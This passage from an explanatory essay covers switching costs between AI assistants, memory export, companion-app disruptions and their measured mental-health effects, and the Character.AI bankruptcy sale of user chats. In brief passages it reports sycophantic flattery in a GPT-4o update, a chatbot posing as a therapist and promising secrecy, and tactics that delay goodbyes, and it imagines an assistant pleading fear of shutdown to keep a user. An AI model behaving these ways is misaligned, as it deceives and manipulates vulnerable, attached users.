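$$T\,(v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}}) > S$$

where $T$ is the number of months Ruth expects to use the new assistant, $v$ is what each assistant is worth to her per month after its fee, and $S$ is the total switching cost. Suppose two assistants are equally good and she is thinking a year ahead. If teaching the new one about herself would take three hours, and she values her time at $20 an hour, $S$ is $60. Her present provider can then charge up to $5 a month more than its rival without making it worthwhile for her to leave. If she would also pay $180 to avoid losing the character, the margin rises to $20 a month. A tool that cut the three hours to 15 minutes would lower it only to about $15.

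### What users can take with them

By late 2026, users could move stored memory between the main assistants fairly easily. Most assistants let users download their conversations, according to Tech and Social Cohesion. Google and Meta accept chat files from other services, while Claude accepts a summary of what the old assistant remembered. In *ICYMI* (2026), Google invites people to bring both chat archives and AI-written summaries to its Gemini assistant. 蘇's guide for readers in Taiwan, *換AI不用重教一次* (2026), explains how to move memories, chat records and skills between Claude and ChatGPT in either direction, within limits that depend on the user's plan, device and account.

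A summary is quick to move to a new assistant but leaves things out. It might record that Ruth is learning fingerpicking, but not why she calls one piece "the campfire song". An archive contains the full history, but the new assistant has to find the right passage when she mentions the song.

Neither includes the model that produced the old assistant's replies. A new model can read that the old one teased Ruth about her timing, but it will tease her differently. An import also doesn't delete the original, so two companies now hold an intimate record of her life. MediaPost's *Google Lets Users 'Import Memories' Into Gemini* (2026) predicts a substantial impact on advertisers. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, built a tool to show that people can move such data without giving up their privacy.

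### A profile that works with any provider

The user-owned agents described earlier would need a profile that many services could use. In *Enabling User Agency in Scalable Content Recommendations with Large Language Models*, Li, Van den Burg and colleagues (2026) describe one they built at Amazon for news and books.

An agent under the user's control goes through her reading history and uses a language model to suggest which interests might explain each item. It groups the suggestions into plain phrases, such as "indie folk music with acoustic arrangements", and weights each phrase by what she opened and what she ignored. Then it tests this profile on part of her history that it had set aside and uses the language model to revise the profile based on the mistakes, up to ten times.

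The agent and the providers share an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that related texts get similar numbers. To train it, the researchers had a language model read articles and invent interests that might lead someone to open them, so they needed no data about real readers. An item $c$ gets the score

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k w_k\,\text{sim}(d_k, c)$$

where $d_k$ is one of the user's interests, $w_k$ is its weight and sim measures similarity. If Ruth's profile gives "beginner guitar" a weight of 0.7 and "folk singing" 0.3, and a lesson has similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 to them, the lesson scores 0.71. The agent sends only the combined numbers, and the provider returns the items that match best. In principle, a new provider could make good recommendations to Ruth on her first day.

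In tests with samples of 300 readers, the profiles ranked a news article that someone had opened above one they had ignored 76.9% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the best rival method. For books, the figures were 69.6% and 66.6%. Users could also change their recommendations by editing the profile. When the researchers added an interest by hand, 88% of users got recommendations on that topic, and when they deleted one, 15% still got them.

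The design's main purpose is to let one profile work with several providers, but Li and colleagues didn't test this. They acknowledge that companies may keep their own embedding models. If they do, the agent would need a separate profile for each company. An established platform also has little reason to join a scheme that makes it easier for users to leave. The profile carries only Ruth's tastes, so it wouldn't help someone who misses a companion.

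### When the company changes the companion

In February 2023, Replika's maker removed erotic role play from the app without warning, under regulatory and safety pressure. Yuan's *I–Thou, I–It, I–AI* retells a Reuters report about a man in Denver who had considered himself married to his Replika for three years. After the change, the chatbot suddenly refused his advances, and he called it "a shell of her former self". The app still worked, but he had lost the relationship he valued. Do and colleagues cite research on this episode, which found that such a change could make a companion seem like a different being, lead users to mourn it, and damage their mental health.

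OpenAI caused a larger protest on August 7, 2025, when it released GPT-5 and removed users' access to GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. Some users described the old model as a friend and its removal as a personal loss. OpenAI restored it to paying subscribers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. An analysis of the protest, which used the slogan #Keep4o, found that people objected both because they relied on the model practically and because they saw it as an irreplaceable companion. Whether they had a choice also affected how they judged the change.

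This backlash prompted Lee and colleagues to study people with AI partners. Participants found changes made by AI companies more disruptive than the views of friends, online communities or the public. Some responded by rewriting their companion's instructions or recreating the companion on another company's system.

The companion app Soulmate closed with about a week's notice, and its users could not ask for an old version back. Many of the 58 users in a study of the closure described it as a death, and they often tried to rebuild their companion elsewhere.

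### Thirty disruptions compared

Do and colleagues collected 30 cases of companies withdrawing, restricting or changing a service, on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. In eleven, the company withdrew a service, character or model. In seven, it limited how much people could chat or how much history they could keep. Chai, for example, tried showing users only their last 14 days of conversation. Companies restricted what people could talk about in five cases, changed the underlying model in four, and removed a way of reaching the service in two. In the remaining case, Replika removed a feature. Half of the 30 changes were made for safety or legal reasons. Companies gave adequate notice in ten cases and practical help, such as a way to export conversations, in eight.

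For 19 of the events, the researchers analysed 7.1 million posts and comments from Reddit communities devoted to the platforms, from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after it. Software labelled each one for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. In simplified form, they then modelled the daily share of posts with each sign, on a log-odds scale, as

$$y_t = \alpha + \beta t + \lambda x_t + D_t\,(\theta + \psi t)$$

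Here $t$ is the number of days from the disruption, $\alpha + \beta t$ is the trend beforehand, and $x_t$ measures the same sign in unrelated communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. The indicator $D_t$ is 0 before the disruption and 1 afterwards, so $\theta$ is the immediate jump and $\psi$ is the change in the daily trend.

The table shows the jumps as changes in odds. A dash means that no effect passed the researchers' check for false findings.

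| Sign in posts | Average disruption | Extra when users lost something the relationship relied on | Extra when the company gave no practical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | – | – |
| Stress | +5.8% | +12.3% | – |
| Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | +45.6% | – |
| Loneliness | – | +35.2% | +49.2% |
| Depression | – | +9.7% | +7.7% |

If 2% of posts normally showed signs of suicidal thoughts, an average disruption would raise the share to about 2.2%. Where companies gave no help, the extra loneliness shrank by 3.8% a day, so at that rate it would disappear in about ten days. Lack of notice made no detectable difference at first, but the trend in signs of depression was then worse by 1.4% a day.

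These estimates are imprecise. The average change in suicidal thoughts could plausibly be anywhere from a 1% fall to a 25% rise, and the extra loneliness without practical help could be anywhere from 7% to 108%. The researchers also included most events only if users had visibly complained, which makes disruptions look more upsetting than they typically are.

The posts can't show how individuals changed, either, because upset users may post more after a disruption. The software recognises patterns of words, so it may also have flagged people discussing a teenager's suicide that led a company to restrict its service. Still, the jumps were generally larger when users lost something the relationship depended on, which is a good reason for companies to consider more than whether the app still works.

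### The sale of Character.AI

Before filing for bankruptcy, Character.AI removed characters over copyright claims and, in October 2025, announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by late November. When it filed on October 12, 2026, it was, by its own account, losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Its assets included its users' conversations, because it stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

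The Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, along with 39 states and Washington, D.C., asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman in Character.AI's bankruptcy. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the company argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer user data, and the judge encouraged an appointment but didn't require one. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's 48-page draft contract left out all nine conditions the states had set for a sale.

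On November 14, the company chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm created the day before. The proposed agreement didn't require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections or restrict its use of the data (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it disclose that the backer was Octave Advisors, an investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

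Attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C., then objected to the sale. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Duncan's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) explains that the buyer would have had no duty to honour users' deletion requests. The coalition asked the court to exclude, at a minimum, children's conversations and other sensitive information. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) wanted the court to pause the sale and examine how the company had obtained its data. In a test by consumer groups, a Character.AI chatbot had posed as a therapist and promised to keep everything "just between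 you and me".

Smirks and Pangs won the December auction for Character.ai's app and ongoing business with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate $20 million licence to some of the technology, but the licence doesn't cover users' chats. Character.ai says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer will continue to run the platform and receive user data, so people will keep their characters and chat histories. It also says that no under-18 accounts or associated data will transfer. The sale still needs the judge's approval, and a hearing is set for December 7 and 8.

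The terms on minors address much of the coalition's objection but not all of it. The coalition also wanted to protect chats that people wrote as minors, but someone who confided in a chatbot at 16 and is now 19 has an adult account, which those terms don't cover. And the company can't exclude children who gave a false age unless it has identified them.

For adults, continuity and privacy conflict. A user who wants to keep her companion needs the buyer to receive her chats, while someone who left years ago probably doesn't want a stranger to have theirs. The court could require the buyer to get each user's permission before receiving their chats. Even users who agree have no guarantee that their companions will last, since the cash price is only about three times the company's monthly losses.

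### Whether companies owe users a managed ending

Do and colleagues argue that users invest time and share confidences in a relationship that depends on the company to continue. They want companies to give adequate notice of changes, offer temporary access to old models where possible, and help people export or move their conversations. They cite an experiment in which warning people before ending an immersive conversation with an AI reduced their sense of loss, especially among those who were more attached. Manzini and colleagues' duty of care leads to the same conclusion.

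People who share Suleyman's view that an assistant shouldn't pose as a person have reasons to object both to promises that a companion will always be there and to farewell scenes. Such a promise gives users more reason to become attached to the companion, and it makes a good advertisement. A farewell scene may confirm a grieving user's belief that someone is dying, and it gives the company another chance to use the tactics that delay a goodbye.

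Continuity can also preserve harmful behavior. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. A duty to keep that version available would have prevented the withdrawal. Long notice periods would delay changes made for children's safety. A bankrupt company may also be unable to pay to keep old versions available or to run the service through a notice period.

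These objections are strong against a duty to keep a companion running, but much weaker against a duty to give users notice and let them export their data. Announcing a closing date doesn't encourage anyone to believe that the assistant is a person, and lawmakers could allow exceptions for urgent safety changes. Keeping conversations readable for two months would cost far less than running the model, so a company could set the money aside in advance.

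The wording of a notice also affects how easily a user can leave. "This service closes on March 31, and you can download your conversations here" gives Ruth the information she needs. If the assistant said it was afraid of being switched off, she would find it harder to leave.
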